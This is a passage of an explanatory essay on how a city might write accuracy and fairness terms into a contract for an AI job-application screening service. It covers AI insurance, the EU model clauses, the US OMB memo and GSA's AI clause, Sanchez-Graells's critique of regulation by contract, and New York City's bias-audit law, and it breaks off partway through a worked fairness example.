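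Insurers also like predictions that can be checked against later outcomes. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* reports that Mosaic, an insurer based in Bermuda, offers up to €15 million of cover with aiSure for missed accuracy targets. Its examples are a property valuation within 10% of the sale price, a quality-control system that detects 95% of defects and a tool that identifies at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. Mosaic needs past data comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes before it will insure a target. The city has no such data for the applicants it turned away.

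Fairness is harder to insure than accuracy. The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* (2024) explains that an insurable loss has to be measurable and happen by chance. A drop in accuracy after the incoming data changes fits this well. Discrimination is difficult to price because it's unclear how courts will treat AI, but with a threshold on a fairness metric, insurers can treat it as another kind of underperformance.

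Munich Re thinks it can insure the fairness of generative AI on these terms if the parties agree on a metric and a threshold that account for random variation and the effect on accuracy. It also warns that a court can still find a system discriminatory when it does well on the chosen metric. The city might then have to compensate rejected applicants and get no credit, because the supplier had met its objective.

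Proving loss is another obstacle. A bank can add up the fraud a detector missed, but an unfair shortlist may cost the city nothing unless somebody sues. A fixed payment would avoid this problem, as a service credit does. According to the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, some insurers are experimenting with policies that pay a preset amount when a specific AI failure occurs.

When a product relies on another company's model, Munich Re may also pause the guarantee if that model gets significantly worse, or adjust the threshold or the fee. That is sensible for an insurer that can't control the model, but the city could lose its cover just when its shortlists have got worse.

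The supplier could give a warranty without involving an insurer. But the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) advises companies to exclude chance events outside their reasonable control if they don't want their AI warranties to look like insurance. A sudden change in who applies for jobs might be one of those events, so a warranty with this exclusion might not cover the drift that Munich Re and Armilla are willing to insure.

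### Payment by result

Some sellers of customer-service chatbots charge for each enquiry that the chatbot resolves. The customer doesn't pay for an enquiry the chatbot fails to resolve, so it doesn't need to claim a credit. Payment depends on whether the case is resolved, as the parties define it, so this pricing covers neither fairness nor explainability.

Payment by result may even hide unfairness. The city pays about $18 per application on average. Suppose it paid that amount only for correct decisions, and the service was right about all 5,000 applicants in the larger group and wrong about all 500 in the smaller one. The supplier would still earn 91% of its usual fee. It would have a good reason to be accurate overall, but the city would need a separate fairness objective to protect the smaller group.

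### What the approach needs

For the metric-and-threshold approach to work, the city and its supplier have to agree on the threshold, the starting level, the groups to compare and how to handle measurement error. The city must also be able to take the measurements at a reasonable cost and without relying entirely on the supplier's figures. To compare selection rates, the city has to know which group each applicant belongs to, whereas measuring uptime requires no personal data.

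The penalty for missing a threshold also has to be more than the supplier would spend to meet it. If keeping the shortlists fair cost $30,000 a month, a supplier facing only a $10,000 credit would save $20,000 a month by leaving them unfair.

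## The case for duties to test, document and disclose

A supplier that refuses to promise fair shortlists may still agree to test them every month and send the city the results. Most AI procurement guidance follows this approach. The buyer requires evidence and cooperation in the contract, such as test reports, logs, warnings about changes and access for auditors, and adds numerical limits only where it can.

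### What process duties do well

The main argument for process duties is that a supplier can control whether it tests its service, but not always the result. In the example of the job advertisement that required a licence, a service that made no mistakes still selected the smaller group at half the rate of the larger one. If the contract limited that gap, the supplier would owe $10,000 for something the city had caused. If it instead required the supplier to measure the gap and look for its cause, the supplier would only have to report what it found. The city would learn that its licence requirement had caused the gap, and could decide whether the job needs one.

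Process duties also meet most of the conditions that make uptime suitable for an SLA, since a missing report is easy to notice and the supplier controls whether it does the work. Deciding whether the report is good enough still takes judgement. A supplier could meet the deadline with a single page about one test, so the contract has to list the tests, the number of applications and the groups to compare.

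Reports can also lead to thresholds later, because they give the supplier the record it needs to price a credit.

A supplier can meet its duties to test, document and disclose and still deliver a bad service. It could report on time every month that, because of a fault, its model selects the smaller group at half the rate of the larger one. Unless the contract also requires the supplier to fix the fault, it will have met its obligations.

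### The EU model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a detailed example of this approach. A network of public buyers published the first version in September 2023, and the Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* add a lighter version for lower-risk systems and a commentary. Buyers can choose whether to use the clauses, which are a working document and attach to a main contract as a schedule. A European city buying the screening service would need the full version, because software that filters job applications is high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

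Before delivery, the supplier must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. If the buyer asks, the supplier must also run tests in the buyer's own environment. The clauses don't define a probabilistic threshold, but one natural reading is a limit that the system must meet with a stated level of confidence. Suppose the city wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, and tests the service on 1,000 applications with known answers. To pass, the service could make at most 38 mistakes. With 45 mistakes, its measured error rate would be 4.5%, but a service with a true rate of 5% would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

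The clauses leave open who chooses the metrics and let the supplier judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. IBM's FactSheets proposal warned against this kind of arrangement. A city using the clauses would do better to write the metrics into the contract before signing.

On fairness, the supplier must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. These duties concern the data more than the shortlist, and they assume that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data used to develop the system. A screening company that builds on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic probably doesn't have that access, and the model's developer may be unwilling to provide it. A drafting note in the clauses calls for other arrangements when only the buyer holds the data, but doesn't cover data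 held by the model's developer.

The documentation duties are stronger. The supplier has to hand over signed and dated test reports, the metrics it used to measure robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, and the system's accuracy for particular groups. The city would learn how accurate the service was for the smaller group, even if the contract set no minimum.

The system must also keep logs. Real-time access to them is optional, and a city that leaves out the option would depend on information requests and audits until the contract ended, when the supplier would hand over whatever logs it controlled. For a three-year contract, these might cover 198,000 applications, and the city would receive them after the last shortlist. Another optional clause requires the supplier to help explain individual decisions to the people affected.

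### The yearly audit

The buyer may audit the supplier once per calendar year, or when there is a substantial modification. The supplier has to provide information, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. The buyer pays any outside auditor and, unless the audit finds a breach, a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs. The buyer can publish the conclusions, which may worry a supplier more than a $10,000 credit would.

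A yearly audit is infrequent compared with an uptime check every minute. If the service went wrong just after an audit in January, it could process about 66,000 applications before the next one. A change of model might not entitle the city to an earlier audit. The clauses define a substantial modification as a change that affects compliance and that the supplier did not foresee in its first assessment, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. A supplier that listed regular model updates in its first assessment could argue that none of them is a substantial modification.

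If an audit finds defects, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for correcting them (a cure period), and a supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default. But this duty applies when the supplier breaches "the obligations under this article", which is the article about audits. A supplier could therefore argue that it is in default only if it obstructs the audit, not if the audit finds that the system is inaccurate. A separate article requires immediate correction of any failure to conform, but sets no deadline and doesn't mention default. A city could fix this by changing "this article" to "these clauses".

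The city would also have to decide what happens if the supplier defaults. The clauses contain no service credits, liquidated damages or express right to terminate, so those have to come from the main contract or national law.

### Where the numbers would go

Article 8 of the clauses requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, safety and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects. Article 9 extends the duty from delivery to the end of the contract. Together they create a duty to achieve an outcome, but a city can't measure whether a level is "appropriate".

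The accuracy figure belongs in Annex G, which consists of one instruction: "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." The city might require the service's assessments to differ from its recruiters' on no more than 5% of 1,000 applications the recruiters have already assessed. It could add a limit of 7% for applicants in the smaller group. With those two numbers, Articles 8 and 9 would require a result for the whole contract, although the result would be agreement with the recruiters, who may be biased.

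Annex H covers robustness through technical and organisational measures, without setting a level of performance. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and the annex lists attacks to consider, such as inputs designed to fool the model. A supplier could satisfy this annex with a plan to test 500 altered CVs every quarter. If the city also wanted to limit how many decisions changed in those tests, it would have to write that limit itself.

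No annex sets a level for fairness. The 7% limit would fit in Annex G because it concerns accuracy. A limit on the gap in selection rates would not, because a service can select two groups at equal rates and still be inaccurate for both. The city could put the selection-rate limit among the metrics for testing, or add an annex.

Some critics call the clauses empty because of these blanks, but no single figure could suit a CV screener, a benefits-fraud detector and a medical scanner. The EU's 2014 cloud guidelines left out thresholds too. However, buyers of cloud services could copy an uptime figure from hundreds of existing contracts, while a buyer filling in Annex G has few to copy from.

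### The AI Act behind the clauses

The duty in Article 8 of the clauses closely follows Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout its life. Article 15 also requires the system's provider, here the screening company, to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The city can start by copying the declared level into Annex G. If the company objects to promising a figure from its own manual, that objection is useful information for the city.

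Article 25(4) of the Act applies one step further up the supply chain, between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component, such as the underlying model. The two must have a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. So the screening company could ask its model supplier for test results and documentation. It could not use Article 25(4) to make the supplier pay part of the $10,000 credit when a fault in the model spoils a shortlist, because the article requires the supplier to cooperate but not to guarantee a result.

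The start date of the Act's duties has been less certain than their content. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules were due to apply to recruitment software from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them for such uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A contract can avoid this uncertainty, because once a supplier has signed the model clauses, Articles 8 and 9 bind it from delivery, whatever date the Act sets.

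### The American memo on unbiased AI

US federal agencies also start from documents, but back them with a stronger threat. A July 2025 executive order directed agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, concerns accurate answers and honesty about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget also known as M-26-04, explains how agencies should apply the order.

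Agencies have to request four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- model, system or data cards, which summarise how the developer trained and tested the product
- guides for users
- a way for users to report bad outputs

For more sensitive uses, an agency can also ask for the results of bias tests, the methods behind them and scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Vought advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Agencies should take into account that vendors reselling somebody else's model may have less to disclose.

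None of these requirements sets a particular score. They have force because a paragraph tells agencies to make them material to eligibility and payment, which is meant to support termination if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Materiality may also matter under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its loss from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. A vendor might therefore take more care over a model card that affects its payment than over one it publishes as marketing.

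The memo would do little to make the city's shortlists fairer, because it uses "unbiased" mostly to refer to the ideology of a model's answers. A service could be truthful and politically neutral and still select people from the smaller group at half the rate of the larger one. The memo also expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the budget office extends it, so it could lapse before a three-year contract signed today ends.

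### How the GSA's clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which many federal agencies buy. In March 2026 it proposed a standard AI clause. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would require contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles and to provide existing documents on request, including those on known biases and test methods. The government could also run its own automated tests on the live system at any time, with tools the contractor must provide, but would not have to reveal its test data or methods. If the government terminated the contract because the system violated the principles, the contractor would owe reasonable decommissioning costs.

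If a supplier knows the test questions, it can train its model on them, and the score becomes a poor measure of how the model treats new cases. Keeping the test secret helps prevent this, but then the supplier can't estimate how often it will fail, so it can't price the risk, and it has no way to dispute a bad result. A city could keep its 1,000 test applications secret and still publish the pass mark and how it chose the applications. That would prevent most cheating and let the supplier build a similar test of its own.

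Industry objected to much of the March draft, and GSA published a revision in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two versions. GSA dropped the words "commercial efforts", so contractors had to "ensure" that their systems followed the principles, which turned a process duty into an outcome duty. The government could still keep its benchmarks secret, but had to reveal them if it used biased output to justify action against a contractor. Contracting officers, who sign for the government, also had to cap decommissioning costs in advance, as a percentage of the contract's value. The June draft added trade secret protection, as well as written notice and a chance to cure before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

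The June draft drew more than 75 comments. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, wanted a phased timetable and more clarity about which contracts the clause covered. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

The objection most relevant to an SLA comes from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government. Many of these companies build on other companies' models. The coalition's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argues that these contractors can't guarantee a model's neutrality or force its developer to disclose more. It asks for a safe harbour, under which a contractor would not be liable if the developer refused to cooperate.

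The coalition's members have an obvious interest in lower liability, but they are right that model developers' standard terms would leave a contractor to carry the risk alone. Under a complete safe harbour, however, nobody would answer for a failure, because the contractor would be excused and the government would have no contract with the developer. The contractor also chose the model and could have chosen a developer with better terms.

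### What happened after August

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause is a "class deviation", which works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors now have to use "reasonable efforts" to make their models factual and objective, which replaces a duty to ensure that result that had lasted about three months.

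| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty about output | Commercial efforts to follow the principles | Ensure that the system follows them | Reasonable efforts towards factual, objective answers |
| Government's own tests | At any time, with no duty to disclose methods | At any time, with disclosure if bias is the reason for adverse action | Government keeps the right to test |
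| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), saying it reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported tests for bias but worried about another item on the government's list, "unsolicited ideological content", because people disagree about what is ideological. A right to test is easier to draft than a threshold, but the parties still need to know what they are testing for.

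If the city had similar terms and a one-year order worth $1.2 million, the supplier could owe up to $300,000 in decommissioning costs under the final clause, equal to 30 monthly service credits. But it would owe this only after a termination for cause, and a supplier that had made reasonable efforts would have a good argument that there was no cause.

The right to suspend doesn't depend on proving a breach. It suits a federal agency that can switch to another chatbot, but is less useful to a city with 5,500 applications to process. Reading them by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 458 hours, or nearly three people's full-time work for a month.

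The duties to give notice are more precise than the duty about output. A contractor must report a material change that degrades performance or truthfulness, or weakens safeguards, within seven days of identifying it. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Contractors must also summarise the steps that an AI agent took, where the system records them, although the clause states that the summary isn't a faithful account of the model's reasoning.

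*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the clause's terms on model changes. Those terms require the contractor to make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days before a major version change and 15 days before a minor one. With such a term, the city could run the same 1,000 applications through both versions and compare the shortlists before losing access to the old model.

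Customers may still have little time to test a replacement model. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, which gave customers 61 days. OpenAI had scheduled its own evaluation tools to shut down on the same day, so a customer that relied on them would have had to replace its tests while testing a new model. When another company controls the retirement date, the GSA clause requires the contractor only to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor. Zava advises preparing the tests beforehand, because a buyer without tests can make little use of an evaluation period.

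### Other model terms

Other public-sector guidance has a similar emphasis. The engineering association IEEE's standard 3119-2025 sets out a process for procuring AI, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mainly American local governments, has a FactSheet for vendors to complete, much as IBM's researchers proposed, and an accompanying vendor agreement. Its templates are probably the closest match for the city, which lacks GSA's bargaining power and staff.

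Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses that cover both the AI an agency buys and the AI a seller uses in its own work. A 2024 UK government procurement note suggests disclosure questions for bidders about their use of AI. These questions help a buyer choose a supplier, but the buyer would have to make the answers part of the contract to enforce them.

### Sorting the duties

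The table below divides the EU and US duties into outcome and process duties. "EU" means the model clauses for high-risk AI, and "GSA" means the final clause unless the table names a draft.

| Duty | Source | Kind | Number already filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the accuracy levels in Annex G | EU | Outcome | None |
| Achieve appropriate robustness | EU | Outcome | None |
| Make the system transparent enough for the buyer to interpret its output | EU | Outcome | None |
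| Ensure that output follows the unbiased AI principles | GSA's June draft | Outcome | None |
| Correct the defects an audit finds | EU | Outcome | None; the buyer sets the deadline |
| Test before delivery against agreed metrics | EU | Process | None |
| Examine data for bias and act on it | EU | Process | None |
| Carry out the robustness measures in Annex H | EU | Process | None |
| Keep logs and hand them over | EU | Process | None |
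| Cooperate with audits | EU | Process | One per calendar year |
| Provide policies, cards, guides and a feedback channel | M-26-04 | Process | None |
| Make reasonable efforts towards factual output | GSA | Process | None |
| Report harmful changes | GSA | Process | 7 days |
| Report material violations | GSA | Process | 72 hours |
| Try to give access to a new model before the switch | GSA | Process | 30 or 15 days |

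The drafters filled in numbers only for process duties, and these are all deadlines, minimum periods or frequencies. They set no level of performance for any outcome duty. Two large public buyers, working separately, were willing to specify how quickly a supplier must report a problem or how often they could audit it, but not how fair, explainable or robust its system must be.

The testing duty is the easiest to turn into an outcome duty. The EU clauses require the supplier to test the system against thresholds but do not expressly require the system to meet them. A city could add that requirement, but it would then need to settle everything that a binding threshold requires, including who pays when the city's own job advertisement causes the failure.

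Missing a threshold can also require the supplier to do work instead of paying. Suppose the monthly report shows that the smaller group's selection rate has fallen below an agreed share of the larger group's. The supplier has 15 days to find the cause and propose a correction, and it owes the $10,000 credit only if it misses that deadline. A supplier might accept this more readily than a fairness guarantee, because it wouldn't pay for a gap that the city had created. However, it could blame the city's advertisements in every monthly report. After two such reports in a row, the contract could let the city bring in an independent auditor, at the supplier's expense if the fault is in the model.

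## The case that contracts cannot do a regulator's work

Terms like these help only if the city can draft them well and is willing to enforce them. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, thinks most public buyers lack the skill. He objects to "regulation by contract", in which a government relies on public buyers to secure trustworthy AI through their purchasing terms.

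### Who fills in the blanks

When the first EU model clauses came out in 2023, Sanchez-Graells called them "primarily an empty regulatory shell". They oblige a supplier to make its system "sufficiently transparent", for example, but leave the measures to an annex that nobody has filled in. The clauses on human oversight, accuracy and robustness do the same.

Sanchez-Graells expects buyers to fill in these annexes by referring to a technical standard, negotiating with the supplier, or asking bidders to propose their own levels. He thinks the buyer becomes a "rule-taker" in every case, because industry strongly influences standards and suppliers know far more about their systems than buyers do.

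Suppose the screening service disagrees with the city's recruiters about 6% of applicants, and the supplier proposes a limit of 8%. The city has nothing to compare this with, so it writes 8% into the annex on accuracy. That allows 440 disagreements a month, when the service normally produces 330. The contract has a metric, a threshold and a credit, but it gives the supplier no reason to improve the service.

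A few skilled and well-funded buyers could do better, but Sanchez-Graells thinks they would have written similar terms without the clauses. He worries more that other buyers will attach the clauses and assume they have dealt with the problem.

The Commission's March 2025 update didn't change his mind. He wrote that on content "nothing has really changed", and that the clauses needed a library of worked-out options for each annex.

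Private model terms can have the same weakness. The Society for Computers and Law publishes one version of its AI clauses that favours the supplier and one that favours the customer, and only the customer's version covers explainability. It requires the supplier to provide, on request, the logic behind an individual output and the features that contributed most to the system's output, in accordance with "Good Industry Practice". The parties have to define that phrase themselves, and Sanchez-Graells warns that a supplier could accept the customer's version and then weaken it through the definition. If the city's contract defined good practice as whatever similar products provide, every rejected applicant might get the same list of factors, such as "skills, experience, education".

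### Regulatory tunnelling

Sanchez-Graells calls this loss of control "regulatory tunnelling". Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes it as a shift of decision-making power from the public buyer to the technology provider. It can happen in stages. A law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, a model clause copies that word into a contract, and the contract relies on an industry standard to define it. The supplier, which the law was supposed to restrain, then decides what the law requires by turning the standard into technical measures, or by following its own preferences if there is no standard.

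The buyer may also have trouble controlling its own side. Sanchez-Graells's *Implementation Challenges for the Procurement Act 2023* describes a "two-sided gatekeeping" problem, in which the buyer has to discipline both the supplier and the public body that uses the AI. The city's purchasing office might want to suspend an unfair service while its personnel department wants to keep it running.

This account is plausible, but Sanchez-Graells offered his prediction about the annexes as an "intuition", before buyers had much experience with the clauses. The changes to GSA's clause fit the account fairly well, since even a buyer of that size settled for reasonable efforts after suppliers objected. But some of those objections were sound, so the changes aren't clear evidence that industry captured the process.

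### A regulator for public-sector AI

In an article for the Socio-Legal Studies Association, Sanchez-Graells proposes moving the regulator's work from procurement to an "AI in the Public Sector Authority", which would oversee both the purchase and the use of digital technology. It would decide whether a public body could buy an AI system. It would also certify the standards behind the purchase. He wants the authority to be independent, with powers set by statute, and to cover systems that public bodies build as well as those they buy, which would stop departments from avoiding scrutiny by building their own.

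Under this scheme, the city would need the authority's permission before signing a contract. The authority could refuse, or require the service to meet a certified standard. The contract would then divide the costs and risks of meeting requirements set by someone else, a role Sanchez-Graells thinks contracts are suited to.

The best argument for the authority is probably that expertise is scarce. If 200 cities each hired one specialist at $150,000 a year, they would spend $30 million a year. An authority could employ 40 specialists for $6 million. But if each specialist could assess ten systems a year and each city wanted to buy five, the authority would receive 1,000 applications a year and could decide only 400. It could save time by assessing popular products once for all cities, but it would still have to examine local use, because a service that is fair for one city's jobs may not be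 fair for another's.

An authority would also face the measurement problems that buyers face. The University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, a policy briefing on this research, notes the lack of generally accepted metrics for explainability. A regulator can't certify a service's explainability until such a metric exists, although it would be better placed than a city to develop one. An Open Contracting Partnership post (2024) also calls for outside oversight but warns that methods for auditing and certifying AI are unsettled. Buyers may therefore be unable to tell whether to trust an AI system's auditor.

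### The people outside the contract

Sanchez-Graells argues in *Privatised border regulation, AI, MigTech and public procurement* that regulation by contract exposes everyone, not just public bodies, to harm. A contract is poorly suited to protecting the public because they aren't parties to it.

The city's 5,500 monthly applicants are not parties to the screening contract. In most legal systems, only the parties can enforce a contract unless they intended to give an outsider that right, and commercial contracts often exclude that right. If a shortlist misses its fairness objective, the city receives the $10,000 credit and has no duty to share it with applicants. Divided among the 500 applicants in the smaller group, the credit would come to $20 each.

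A rejected applicant may be able to sue the city for discrimination, and the city may want the supplier to promise to pay if that happens. This promise, called an indemnity, protects the city's budget but does nothing for applicants who never learn that software rejected them or who can't afford a lawyer.

The city may even have a reason not to enforce its own fairness term. A written claim for a credit because the shortlists were unfair would be useful evidence for anyone suing the city. Its lawyers might advise against claiming $10,000 if doing so could help prove a case that could cost the city millions.

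Applicants would benefit more if the contract required the supplier to pay for people to reread every application from the affected group. At five minutes each, 500 applications would take about 42 hours. But only the city could demand this, and it would still have to admit that something had gone wrong.

Legislators can give applicants rights of their own. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes New York state bills that would let applicants sue employers and the developers and vendors of hiring tools. A supplier is unlikely to grant such a right by contract, because up to 5,500 more applicants could then bring claims against it every month.

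### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, is meant to protect job applicants from biased software. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Because it is a statute, it bears on contracts only by analogy. But its duties to test and disclose resemble the process duties in the EU clauses, and researchers and auditors have checked how well the New York duties work.

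The law doesn't require a fair result, so an employer whose audit finds a large gap between groups can publish the result and keep using the tool. The rules specify which rates the auditor must calculate. But as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, they let the auditor decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor therefore has to fill in blanks much like those in the model clauses.

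*Null Compliance* (2024) is the main study of how employers responded. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and some may have sent notices by email. Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The study uses "null compliance" for a situation in which nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing report is a breach.

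The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports fell below the four-fifths level that US employers use as a rule of thumb for discrimination. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. An employer might reasonably prefer a fine of up to $1,500 a day to publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. The city faced much the same choice over its $10,000 credit.

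The students mostly found no reports at all. This differs somewhat from the complacency that Sanchez-Graells predicted, because box-ticking would have produced many uninformative reports.

Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. In addition, 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

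Mayuga (2025), who then ran the department, explained to the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Mayuga added that it had received few complaints, but this is less reassuring because the hotline had not worked.

The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and a larger budget and staff. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, pricing models and chatbots. It is too early to say whether employers will publish more audits as a result.

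Other legislatures have chosen different duties. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, report that Connecticut will require employers to give notice from October 2027 but won't require bias audits. Illinois has come closest to an outcome duty. Since January 2026 it has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, though it has postponed the detailed rules on notifying employees.

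New York's experience supports Sanchez-Graells's view that duties to test and disclose achieve little unless someone competent checks the results. It also shows a risk in his solution, because the body that failed to check them was a public regulator. The authority he proposes would be a specialist, but it would need enough money and staff to avoid the same problem. One advantage of the city's contract over the law is that it names the software it covers, so the supplier can't decide for itself that the term doesn't apply.

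### How American cities buy AI

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence on contracts. It draws on interviews, held between December 2023 and June 2024, with 19 employees who oversee AI purchasing in seven US cities. The sample is small, leans towards large cities and leaves out suppliers, so the study is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often.

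Much of the AI that cities use never goes through a formal tender. Employees can buy cheap tools on a city purchasing card or use free ones, and companies sometimes donate software. Cities also "piggyback" on contracts that other governments have negotiated, and often accept the existing terms. Suppliers can also add AI features to software that a city already has under contract.

The screening service costs $1.2 million a year, so it would probably have to go to tender. But a recruiter could paste CVs into a free chatbot without the city knowing, and no fairness clause would apply. New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), which covers a separate state audit.

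Formal purchases had problems too. Suppliers often refused to complete the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet or answer basic questions, citing intellectual property. Three employees said suppliers had turned down requests for detailed accuracy figures, such as a breakdown by demographic group. One city struggled to reach its supplier and then discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. After harms came to light, three employees regretted how they had negotiated a contract.

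Even when suppliers provided figures, the cities didn't always know how to use them. A privacy manager whom Johnson and colleagues call Jennifer asked how her department could tell whether a reported score was good. Several employees wanted clear thresholds, but the existing guidance deliberately leaves each city to set its own. This strongly supports Sanchez-Graells's claim that many buyers can't fill in the annexes.

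Some cities did reject a product, drop it or limit its use. Rebecca, an IT director, asked an AI supplier for basic information about its model's performance and was told that it was "proprietary". Under city policy, an AI review was compulsory and that answer was unacceptable, so she didn't buy the system. Another city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the software's AI notetaker. A third city's drone supplier was open about its system's limitations, which helped the city avoid using the drones in places where they were inaccurate.

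None of these cities relied on a supplier's failure to meet an agreed target. Rebecca had power because of city policy and because she hadn't signed yet. The second city could stop paying, which is harder when a product is part of essential infrastructure. In cities where AI reviewers couldn't block a purchase, many systems that failed to meet the city's standards went ahead anyway. Giving those reviewers a veto may therefore do more good than adding contract terms.

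### What a contract can still do

A good reply to Sanchez-Graells is that the city has to hire people now. If it waited two years for a suitable regulator, the service would process 132,000 applications in the meantime. Even an imperfect contract binds the supplier as soon as both sides sign.

A contract can also be tailored to one use. A regulator would have to write a rule that worked for teachers, bus drivers and accountants across many employers, whereas the city and its supplier can choose the jobs, the groups to compare and the test applications, and change them when the city starts recruiting for a new kind of work.

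Contracts can also make regulation work better. Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, but most employers lease their tools, and they and their auditors usually lack access to the supplier's training data and internal systems. A contract can require the supplier to provide that access. Cunningham and Witt advise employers to contract for help with audits and for notice of changes.

The skills problem is harder to answer, but cities don't have to solve it alone. If 50 cities contributed $5,000 each, half of one monthly credit, they would have $250,000 to develop the kind of library that Sanchez-Graells recommends. Piggybacking could then be useful, because a city that joined a well-drafted contract would also get its tests and thresholds. The city would still need to check that they suited its own applicants, and someone would have to read the results.

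The city should also plan for a regulator introducing rules partway through the contract. It could include a clause that replaces the figure in the annex with any stricter legal requirement, and settle in advance who pays for the change. Otherwise the supplier could treat the new rule as extra work and ask for a higher fee.

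## Can fairness be agreed as a number?

Whoever sets the fairness requirement, whether a regulator or the city, has to choose a metric before choosing a figure. Three metrics are realistic candidates for the screening contract.

| Metric | Formula | Who cares about it most |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | Share of the smaller group shortlisted ÷ share of the larger group shortlisted | Anyone worried about who gets through |
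| True-positive rate | Qualified people shortlisted ÷ all qualified people, for each group | A qualified applicant |
| Precision | Qualified people shortlisted ÷ all people shortlisted, for each group | The recruiter who reads the shortlist |

The usual minimum for the selection-rate ratio is 0.8, which comes from US federal guidelines issued in 1978. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies compare each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate, and generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact". On the other two metrics, a service is fair if the rates for the two groups are equal, or close enough that the parties accept the difference.

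The ratio is by far the easiest to measure because nobody has to decide who was qualified. For the same reason, it can't distinguish bias in the service from differences between the applicants.

### One shortlist, two passes and a failure

Suppose 20% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller group are qualified. In both groups, the service shortlists 70% of the qualified people, and half of those it shortlists are qualified.

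| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 500 |
| Qualified | 1,000 | 50 |
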